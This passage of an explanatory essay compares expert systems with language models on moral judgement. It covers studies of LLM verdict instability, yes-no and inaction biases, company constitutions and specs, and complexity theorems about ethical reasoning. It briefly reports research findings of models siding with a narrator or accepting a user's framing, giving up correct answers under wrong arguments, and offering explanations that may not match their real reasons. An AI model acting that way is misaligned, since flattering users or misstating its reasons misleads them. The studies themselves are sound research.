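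When the researchers averaged each model's choices over all 12 sets, four of the five models had nearly the same sensible ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least serious. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, this average ranking didn't match the choices in any single set. A benchmark that reports only averages can therefore make a model seem to weigh moral principles consistently when its individual verdicts are inconsistent.

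The experiment used the probabilities of the first word of each answer, with the models' reasoning turned off, so a model that works through the case before answering might do better. People are also sensitive to the order of options, as Wasson and colleagues acknowledge, although earlier work found that human moral choices fit rankings under suitable statistical tests.

### "Yes", "no" and doing nothing

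Cheung, Maier and Lieder compared language models with people in *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*. In their first study, they gave 22 dilemmas to GPT-4, Llama 3, Claude 3 and 285 Americans, and found that the models preferred inaction more strongly than people did. In a second study, all the models except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no" however the question was phrased, while people did not.

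In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) looked for the cause in ten newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3 Flash. The study used 20 dilemmas and about 1.35 million separate questions. Someone with a settled view should answer "yes" to "Do you approve?" and "no" to "Do you oppose?", or the reverse. On Huang's scale, a model that does this consistently scores 0, one that always answers "no" to both scores −1, and one that always answers "yes" to both scores +1.

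With its reasoning turned off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 when the prompt listed "yes" before "no", and −0.49 when it listed "no" first. By comparing the two orders, Huang separated a preference for the word "no" from a preference for whichever option came last. The preference for "no" accounted for −0.70 in both orders. The preference for the last option lowered the score by 0.21 when "no" came last and raised it by 0.21 when "no" came first.

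GPT-5.6-Luna scored only −0.08 and would have passed an ordinary check. Huang then replaced "yes" and "no" with the labels A and B, and balanced the labels and their order so that neither could affect the result. The model then scored +0.42, which means it tended to affirm whatever the question proposed, whether approval or opposition. A model can therefore appear consistent because two biases happen to cancel.

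Every model showed some bias in at least one setting, but some of the small effects may be due to chance because Huang made many comparisons without adjusting for their number. Reasoning reduced the largest biases, moving Claude Sonnet 4.5's score 0.70 closer to zero and roughly halving GPT-5.6-Luna's hidden preference.

A preference for inaction needs a different test, because there may be good reasons not to act in a particular case. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses two versions of each of 218 dilemmas, so that doing nothing leads to opposite outcomes. In one dilemma, a friend can kill a badly injured deer to end its suffering. The first version asks whether to tell him to do it, and the second asks whether to stop him when he is about to. If a model answers "no" to both, the deer suffers in the first version and dies in the second, so the answers are inconsistent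 about what should happen to the deer.

The share of dilemmas in which the eight models chose inaction in both versions ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the opposite fault, choosing to intervene in both versions of 23% of the dilemmas. Llama 3.1 70B was more consistent, favouring the same outcome in 84% of its pairs of answers, compared with 71% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models were mostly small or old, and larger models in the same family did better, so these figures are probably a poor guide to the best current systems. Lee and colleagues also chose dilemmas likely to reveal the problem.

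### Why unclear cases are less stable

The unstable verdicts in these studies are concentrated in cases where people might reasonably disagree. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's test, about half the verdicts that blamed nobody or everybody changed when the researchers altered the story, compared with only 9% of verdicts that blamed the other party. Lee and colleagues chose their dilemmas by giving a language model five roles, each based on a different moral theory, and keeping the cases on which the roles disagreed. On those cases, the tested models preferred inaction in both versions 30% of the time on average, compared with 12% on the cases the researchers had discarded. Madur's five models gave the same verdict on 79 of 100 cases, but their agreement on the other 21 was close to chance.

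Huang describes this pattern with a formula. Let θ be how strongly a model favours one option when it gives ratings instead of a yes or no, on a scale from −1 to 1. The probability that it chooses that option when it has to pick one is

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ ± *m*)/*s*)),

where *m* is the push from the wording, positive in one version of the question and negative in the other, and *s* is how gradually the model switches between options. Suppose *m* is 0.2 and *s* is 0.1:

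| Strength of preference, θ | Chance of choosing the option in one version | Chance in the other version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Nearly 100% | 99.8% |
| 0.3 | 99% | 73% |
| 0 | 88% | 12% |

The push from the wording is the same in every row, but it has no visible effect in the clear case and nearly decides the verdict in the balanced one. A model that is consistent on easy cases may therefore be as sensitive to wording as an inconsistent model. Huang found signs of this in Gemini 3 Flash, which looked almost unbiased. Only three of the 18 dilemmas in his main analysis were close calls for it, and his estimates suggest that large pulls towards "no" and towards the first option also offset each other. With its reasoning turned off, GPT-5.4-mini was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 and still showed almost no push from the wording, so its consistency in this test wasn't just a result of easy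 cases.

This resembles the problem with the fever rule's sharp cutoff. The model may have learned that a case is finely balanced, but a question that allows only two answers forces it to one side, and a small influence can decide which. If so, asking in a different way should help, and Huang found that it does. When models stated their decisions in their own words, another program could identify the option they had chosen in 97.5% of cases, and these decisions agreed well with the models' ratings. Someone who only wants advice can ask for a rating or a free answer, but a program that decides whether to block a message still needs a cutoff.

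Repeating a question to a learned system can also reveal doubtful cases, because its answers may vary. MYCIN, by contrast, would have recommended the same two weeks of tetracycline for cholera however often a doctor asked. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked models the same question up to 15 times and found that the cases with varying answers were also the ones where the answer was most likely to change when they rewrote the story. A developer could use this variation to send doubtful cases to a person, but would miss cases in which the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

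Much of the brittleness of expert systems seems to remain in machines that learn, but in a different form. An expert system treats the same inputs in the same way but fails where its builders left something out. A language model can respond to almost any case, but its verdict on unclear ones may depend on how the question is worded.

### Consistency without better judgement

Developers can train a model to be more consistent. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes an experiment that rewarded a model for consistent moral arguments during training. Reversing the options changed 14.3% of its verdicts on ambiguous cases before the training and 6.6% afterwards.

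Training made the model more consistent, but its judgement didn't improve to match. When the researchers presented disputes from each side in turn, the trained model took the narrator's side both times in 44% of cases, compared with 45% before training. It also accepted the user's framing of a problem in 7.5% of cases, up from 5.2%. Showing the untrained model four worked examples made it about as consistent as training did, but it then declared 32 of 587 clear cases impossible to resolve, up from 5, and accepted the user's framing 29% of the time. A developer who measured only the effect of reversing the options would have counted both methods as successes.

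Arguments can also change a model's answer. *Who Flips?* (2026) challenged models' correct answers to exam questions with plausible but wrong arguments. The models gave them up more readily on moral disputes, security studies and law than on mathematics. Being open to good arguments is a good quality in a moral adviser, but these arguments were all wrong.

It is unclear how much reasoning at length helps. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four models designed to do this (o3-mini, DeepSeek R1, QwQ-32B and a version of Claude), and 19% of their verdicts still changed when the researchers altered the instructions. Madur compared five models on the 21 disputed cases and found that, on average, 6.7 of the 10 pairs of models agreed with reasoning turned on, up from 5.4 without it. He notes that this increase isn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests he ran. Even if it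 were, it would show only that the models agreed with one another more often.

### Written principles return

Companies that train language models also write down how they want the models to behave. Anthropic published a constitution for its model Claude in 2023 and replaced it in January 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026), one reason was that Claude had trouble applying the company's guidelines to new situations. The model could mishandle requests that its instructions didn't cover, a problem that expert systems also had.

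Anthropic responded by relying less on rules. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*, describes the change as a move away from training the model to follow a simple list. The new document has more than 35,000 tokens (words or parts of words), according to Willison (2026) in *Claude's new constitution*, and much of it is explanation. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, because rules can't anticipate every situation and can lead to bad results when followed rigidly. Their example is a rule that Claude should always recommend professional help in conversations about emotional topics, even when this wouldn't help the person.

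Clancey objected that MYCIN's rule on tetracycline left out the reasons for it. Anthropic's document tries to give such reasons, and a language model may be able to use them because it has already been trained on much text about the situations they refer to.

The constitution still contains some absolute rules, such as a ban on helping anyone make biological weapons (Azar, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*). Askell and colleagues accept that such a rule could be wrong in a rare case, but they think predictability matters more when the possible harm is so great. The results on wrong arguments support this choice, because if a clever argument can change a model's verdict, a rule that allows exceptions for good reasons is easier to get around than one that allows none.

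OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, puts more emphasis on who gives an instruction. In its 2025 versions, OpenAI's fixed rules take priority over a developer's instructions, which take priority over a user's. Other parts are defaults that developers or users can change. This is much like default reasoning with priorities, and it settles many conflicts in advance, but the model still has to use judgement when two principles of equal rank conflict, such as respecting a user's choices and protecting the user from harm.

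In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Jifan Zhang and colleagues generated requests that set one reasonable value against another and gave them to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The models' responses differed widely on more than 70,000 requests, which the researchers used to identify contradictions and ambiguous passages in the companies' specifications for how models should behave. Some disagreement is expected, since the companies want different things from their models. Disagreement between models trained on the same specification is more revealing, because it suggests that the text allows more than one reading.

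### Where the comparison with the 1980s fails

These documents have several of the old problems. They can't cover every case, their principles can conflict, and words such as "harm" have the open texture that troubled legal programmers. Many of their gaps become apparent only when a model handles a case badly, much as McDermott found R1's missing rules by showing its mistakes to experts.

Anthropic uses its constitution during training, to produce example texts and to rank the model's responses, as Azar reports. The finished model also draws on everything else it has learned, so it can recommend replacing the fluids lost to cholera even if no company document mentions the disease. MYCIN's inference engine, by contrast, applied each rule in its knowledge base exactly as written, so its advice left out fluid loss if the rules did. This advantage over expert systems is why a document of general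 principles can help a language model, though it would have been useless to MYCIN.

Contradictions also do less damage in a learned model than in a logical knowledge base. If two passages in a constitution conflict, the model may behave unpredictably in the cases they both cover, but the conflict doesn't lead it to accept every absurd conclusion.

The disadvantage is that nobody can be sure what a change to the text will do. An engineer who deleted one of MYCIN's rules could work out which conclusions depended on it. If Anthropic changes a sentence in its constitution, it has to retrain the model and test it to find out which verdicts changed, and the tests can cover only a small fraction of possible cases.

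It is also harder to find out why a model reached a verdict. MYCIN's WHY command displayed the rule the engine was trying to apply. A language model can explain its moral verdict on request, but the explanation may not be the real reason for it. Madur asked his models to name the ethical theory behind each answer. Turning on reasoning changed 1% to 9% of the verdicts, depending on the model, but 9% to 19% of the named theories. So in many of the cases where the theory changed, the model was justifying the same verdict in a different way.

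## Whether learned systems avoid the cost of reasoning

The theorems about how much computation reasoning takes are mostly about programs that work out what follows from stored sentences. A language model keeps no such list and usually answers a moral question within seconds. Whether it avoids this problem depends on why the computation is needed. Some computation is needed only because of the method, such as trying every combination of true and false, and a better method avoids it. But some questions require a certain amount of computation from any method that always answers them correctly, whether a programmer wrote the method or a computer learned it from examples.

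### Finding the best combination of actions

Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, examined how much computation ethical questions themselves require, using questions from three traditions in moral philosophy. Consequentialism judges actions by their results, and deontology by rules and duties. Virtue ethics is about becoming a good person, which he treated mainly as a problem of learning.

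For consequentialism, he begins by removing all uncertainty. The agent can consult an "oracle", an imaginary device that gives the moral value of any plan's outcome in one step. The number of questions then depends on which plans the agent may consider:

1. If it may perform only one of *n* actions, it asks about each and keeps the best, which takes *n* questions.
2. If it may perform one or two, it also has to ask about every pair. Either of two drugs might help a patient, while both together might be fatal. This takes *n*(*n* + 1)/2 questions.
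3. If it may combine any number of actions, there are 2ⁿ − 1 plans to ask about.
4. If the order matters too, as with an anaesthetic and an operation, the number grows even faster.

| Actions available | One action | Up to two actions | Any combination | Any combination, in any order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 10 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 10 | 55 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 20 | 210 | 1,048,575 | about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ |

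At a billion questions a second, the last entry would take about 210 years. No method can avoid this if each plan can have any value, because the one plan the agent hasn't asked about might be the best.

But that is an extreme assumption. If actions never affect one another, the agent can ask about each action separately and perform all the good ones. In a more realistic, intermediate case, the order doesn't matter and actions affect one another only in pairs. For 20 actions, 210 questions are then enough to determine the value of every combination, but choosing the best one is still NP-hard in general. Learning which actions usually interact could save the agent many questions, but it would still have to choose a combination.

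Without the oracle, the agent also has to predict outcomes. Stenseke reports that if the agent can observe only part of its surroundings, finding the best plan for a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes all of NP, and most computer scientists think it also includes much harder problems. If the agent has to plan for an unlimited future, no program can always find the best plan.

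### The cost of the golden rule

Deontology looks cheaper, because a program with the rule "in situation X, do Y" can look up its answer in one step. But somebody has to choose the rule, and the program has to recognise situation X. Stenseke therefore also considers rules that contain their own test, such as the golden rule of treating others as you would like them to treat you:

1. In the simplest version, the agent checks each action against its own preferences. With 20 actions and 50 preferences, this takes 1,000 checks. It also gives some bad answers, since a judge who doesn't want to go to prison could never send anyone there.
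2. A better version uses the preferences of the people affected. With 1,000 of them, there are a million checks. That is still quick, but the agent needs to know what a thousand people want.
3. What other people do may depend on what they expect of the agent, which depends on what they think the agent expects of them. If the agent considers four possible descriptions of the others at each of four levels of expectation, it has 4⁴ = 256 planning problems to solve. Each is of the PSPACE-complete kind described above.

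Finding rules that would be best for everyone is harder still. In game theory, a set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if nobody can do better by changing only their own strategy. Finding the equilibrium with the greatest total benefit is NP-hard, and so is getting close to it. People can sometimes avoid such calculations by changing the situation. For example, if one child cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece, neither has to work out a fair division.

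Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible, but his conclusion depends on several assumptions. He treats ethical questions as well-defined problems with numerical values, considers the worst case, and mostly requires the best answer, not just a good one. He also assumes that P and NP are different and that no realistic computer is fundamentally faster than an ordinary one. A "perfect" machine would have to find the best answer quickly in every case, which no person can do either. He accepts that complexity is not an obstacle in small problems, since four actions have only 15 combinations.

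### Checking a plan that already exists

A machine may only need to avoid doing wrong, and checking that one plan is permissible sounds easier than finding the best plan. In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019) studied whether it is. They described situations in a standard planning language, where each action has conditions and effects, and gave a moral value to every action and fact. They defined six moral principles and applied them to two trolley cases, diverting the trolley onto one worker (Switch) and pushing a man off a bridge (Footbridge).

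| Principle | A plan is permissible if | Switch | Footbridge | Difficulty of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | None of its actions is bad in itself | Yes | No | Polynomial |
| Do no harm | Leaving out parts of it would not prevent any harm in the final outcome | No | No | Co-NP-complete |
| Do no instrumental harm | No harm in the final outcome is a means to the goal | Yes | No | Co-NP-complete |
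| Double effect | No action is bad, the goals include something good and nothing bad, no harm is a means, and the good outweighs the bad | Yes | No | Co-NP-complete |
| Asimov's first law | No other plan would prevent any harm in the final outcome | No | No | PSPACE-complete |
| Utilitarianism | No better outcome was possible | Yes | Yes | PSPACE-complete |

The do-no-harm principle is hard to check because several actions can cause the same harm. Suppose a robot turns on two heaters, and either one is enough to ruin a painting. The painting survives only if the robot leaves both off, so a program that tests leaving out one action at a time would miss the harm. Testing every combination would catch it, but a plan with 30 actions has about a billion subsets. Lindner and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time method works for every plan, unless every problem in NP can be solved in polynomial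 time. In their proof, performing an action makes a statement true, leaving it out makes the statement false, and the harm disappears only if the statements satisfy a set of conditions. A fast test for harm would therefore also solve the satisfiability problem quickly.

Utilitarianism is harder because the program has to consider everything the robot could have done instead. A simplified version of the proof starts from any planning problem, such as whether a robot can get into a locked room. It then adds two buttons that each do one unit of good, one that the robot can press from anywhere and one inside the room. The plan "press the first button" is permissible only if the robot can't get into the room, because otherwise it could have pressed both buttons and done two units of good. So the program has to solve the whole planning problem to judge this one-step plan.

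The deontological check is fast because someone has already labelled pushing as bad, so the program only has to read the label on each action. If it also had to work out whether a push was an assault or a rescue, the check might take much longer. In *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, Stenseke and Balkenius mention a 2005 analysis by Reynolds in which deontology and consequentialism both took exponential time in the worst case. That result need not conflict with the fast check, because the difficulty depends on how a researcher turns an ethical theory into a formal question.

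### What learning can save

Stenseke and Balkenius also measured how much computation a program can save by storing its answers. They simulated ten situations, each with several possible actions whose values lay between −40 and +40. The programs weren't given these values in advance. One program tried every action and then compared all the values again at each decision. Another accepted any action with a positive value, which was faster but gave worse results. A third tried every action and then stored the best one as a rule for that situation. It did as well as the first program with one twentieth of the computation.

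The saving depended on the same ten situations recurring and on the values staying the same. Once the third program had stored a rule, it never evaluated the alternatives again. A system that learns from more varied cases has to generalise, which moves much of the computation to training. As Stenseke and Balkenius point out, the decision itself may then take very little computation.

In *Learning to Reason* (1994), the computer scientists Roni Khardon and Dan Roth gave a more general argument for learning. The usual approach was to learn a set of sentences and then reason from them, and either task can be intractable. Khardon and Roth combined the two tasks and found a method for each of two classes of knowledge bases. One class had no efficient reasoning algorithm when written as sentences, and nobody knew how to learn the other in the traditional way.

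In *Reasoning with Models*, also from 1994, they stored a knowledge base as a set of its models instead of as sentences. A simple example shows why examples can make reasoning faster:

1. A program records 500 situations, chosen at random from those that actually occur.
2. Someone asks whether a general claim is true, for instance that patients with a certain rash never have a certain disease.
3. The program looks for a recorded situation in which the claim is false. If it finds one, it answers no. Otherwise it answers yes.

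The program never has to search through combinations of true and false values, however complicated the subject is. If the claim is false in 1% of situations, the chance that none of the 500 records is a counterexample is under 0.7%. But if the claim is false in one situation in 10,000, the program will wrongly answer yes about 95% of the time.

This doesn't contradict the theorems, because the program solves an easier problem. It tests whether a claim holds in nearly all the situations that occur, while entailment requires the claim to hold in every possible situation. The easier problem is the useful one for many purposes, but in ethics a rare exception may matter most, such as a promise that someone can keep only by letting a person die.

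The records in this example are also complete, while records of real cases often leave out relevant facts. In *Learning to Reason with a Restricted View*, Khardon and Roth studied learners that see only part of each situation. They found a tradeoff between how easy the knowledge is to learn, how much help the learner gets, and how many kinds of question the learner is guaranteed to answer correctly.

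### What learning itself costs

No learning method works well on every task. If every possible sequence of sunny and rainy days were equally likely, any way of predicting tomorrow's weather would be right half the time on average. A learner therefore has to assume something about the patterns it will meet. Stenseke uses a standard formula from learning theory to show how much such an assumption can save:

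*n* = (1/*ε*) × ln(|*H*|/*δ*)

Here |*H*| is the number of rules the learner can choose from, one of which must be correct. If the learner picks a rule that fits *n* random examples, then with probability at least 1 − *δ* the rule will be wrong in at most a fraction *ε* of future cases.

Suppose each case has 30 yes-or-no features, and we want 99% confidence that the learned rule is wrong on at most 5% of cases. If the learner is limited to rules that join features with "and", such as "the act hurts someone and the person did not consent", there are 3³⁰ possible rules, because a rule can require, exclude or ignore each feature. About 750 examples are enough. If the learner can use any possible way of dividing the cases into right and wrong, the formula gives about 15 billion examples, although only about a billion different cases are possible.

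Having enough examples doesn't guarantee that the learner can find the rule quickly. Take the rule that an act is wrong if it hurts someone (*a*) without their consent (*b*), or breaks a promise (*c*) without a good reason (*d*). Stenseke reports that learning rules of this form, with two groups of conditions joined by "or", is intractable if the learner has to state its answer in the same form. But the rule can also take another form:

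(*a* ∧ *b*) ∨ (*c* ∧ *d*) is equivalent to (*a* ∨ *c*) ∧ (*a* ∨ *d*) ∧ (*b* ∨ *c*) ∧ (*b* ∨ *d*)

With 30 features, there are fewer than 2,000 possible clauses like "*a* or *c*". The learner can start with all of them and delete each clause that is false of at least one wrong act in the examples. This takes polynomial time, so the difficulty came from the form of the answer, not from the task.

The method depends on correct examples. If someone labels a harmless act as wrong, the learner may delete a clause that belongs in the rule. A learner that weighs considerations against each other, as the Andersons' program did with duties, also depends on correct examples. Finding suitable weights takes polynomial time if some set of weights fits all the examples. If none does, finding the weights with the fewest errors is NP-hard. Moral judgements from many people will almost always include some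 disagreement, so in practice the problem is likely to be the NP-hard one. Neural networks still often learn well from such data, and Stenseke acknowledges that researchers cannot rigorously explain why.

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues made the much stronger claim that learning human-like cognition from data is itself intractable. They imagined an engineer who can get as many examples of human behaviour as she wants. She has to find a program of limited size that behaves like a person slightly more often than it would by chance. A fast method that could always find such a program could also solve a problem already known to be intractable, that of distinguishing data that a short program predicts perfectly from data that no short program predicts better than chance.

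Michael Guerzhoy replied the same year, in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof covers data with any pattern, including artificial patterns that are extremely hard to find, but human behaviour is one particular source of data and may have a structure that makes it easier to learn. He adds that a valid proof would need to define "human-like" exactly and account for which patterns a particular learning system tends to find.

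Guerzhoy's objection is convincing. Structure also makes many large industrial formulas manageable for SAT solvers. But he doesn't show that human behaviour has enough structure for a machine to learn it fully, so the question remains open.

### What a transformer can compute

Most language models are transformers, neural networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all the words at once, which is fast. But a single pass allows only a fixed number of steps in sequence, no matter how long the input is. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that a transformer whose numbers have limited precision can therefore solve only a restricted class of problems in one pass.

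Applying Horn rules is probably outside that class, because a rule may depend on the results of other rules, which may depend on still others. The engine in the penicillin example applies its rules one at a time. If a widely held conjecture is true, no single transformer can do the same work in one pass for rule sets of every size. A large transformer may still handle every rule set that people give it in practice.

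A model can also write out intermediate steps, which become part of its input for the next pass. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2024) showed that if the number of written steps can grow polynomially with the length of the input, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. These problems include reasoning with Horn rules but, unless P = NP, not the do-no-harm check in the worst case, which might need exponentially many steps. These results describe what some transformer could do, and training may not produce that transformer.

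Early tests of reasoning models on logic puzzles seemed to show this limit. *ZebraLogic* (Lin and colleagues, 2025) used puzzles in which the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house, what they drink and so on. A puzzle with six houses and six attributes has about 10¹⁷ possible arrangements. The best models of the time solved nearly all the smallest puzzles but fewer than half of the largest.

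*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a paper from Apple, reported that models' accuracy fell to zero on larger versions of several puzzles. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves disks between three pegs. The rule for solving it is simple, but 15 disks take 32,767 moves, so a model could fail because the answer was too long to write out. Critics also pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles, which resembled McCarthy's missionaries and cannibals, had no solution.

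Newer models have replaced all of these, so the puzzle sizes at which the older models failed are now only of historical interest. Nobody could have derived those sizes from worst-case theorems. A current model can also write a program or pass the puzzle to a solver, in which case it has the solver's strengths and limits.

### Approximate answers in ethics

If the best answer takes too long to find, a machine can look for one that is good enough. In computer science, an approximation method comes with a guarantee, for example that its answer is always at least half as good as the best. Suppose a method with that guarantee produces a rescue plan that saves 50 people. We then know that no plan can save more than 100, even without knowing the best plan. Sometimes a simpler calculation gives a tighter limit. If the boats can carry only 60 people, the plan is at least five sixths as good as the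 best.

Language models' moral judgements have no such guarantee. A developer can measure how often a model disagrees with people's verdicts, but the people may be wrong. A model that agrees with them 95% of the time might make all its mistakes on trivial quarrels, or all of them on life-and-death decisions. People may agree to judge a rescue by the number of lives saved, but they may have no shared scale for calling one plan "half as good" as another when the plans trade honesty against kindness.

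Stenseke points out that anyone who accepts an approximate answer must specify how far from the best it may be, and that this is itself a moral question. An emergency may justify a quick and rough decision, while a court usually has time for a careful one. Moral philosophers could object that people only have to avoid impermissible actions, not find the best one. That removes the need to measure how far an action is from the best, but Lindner and colleagues showed that checking permissibility can also be intractable.

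Stenseke also concludes that a moral theory meant to guide action should pose only problems that people or machines can solve with the time, memory and knowledge they have. He calls this the Moral Tractability Thesis. It would count against a theory that requires an agent to compare every possible plan, but such a theory could still be correct about which plan is best, even if nobody can use it to choose one.

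A critic can sometimes prove that a machine's answer is wrong even when nobody can measure how far it is from the best one. To show that a plan breaks the do-no-harm principle, the critic need only name the harm and the actions that the machine should have left out, and anyone can check this by following the plan without them. To show that a plan falls short under utilitarianism, the critic need only describe one with a better outcome, as long as it is short enough to follow. Finding such a counterexample may take a very long search, and failing to find one proves little.
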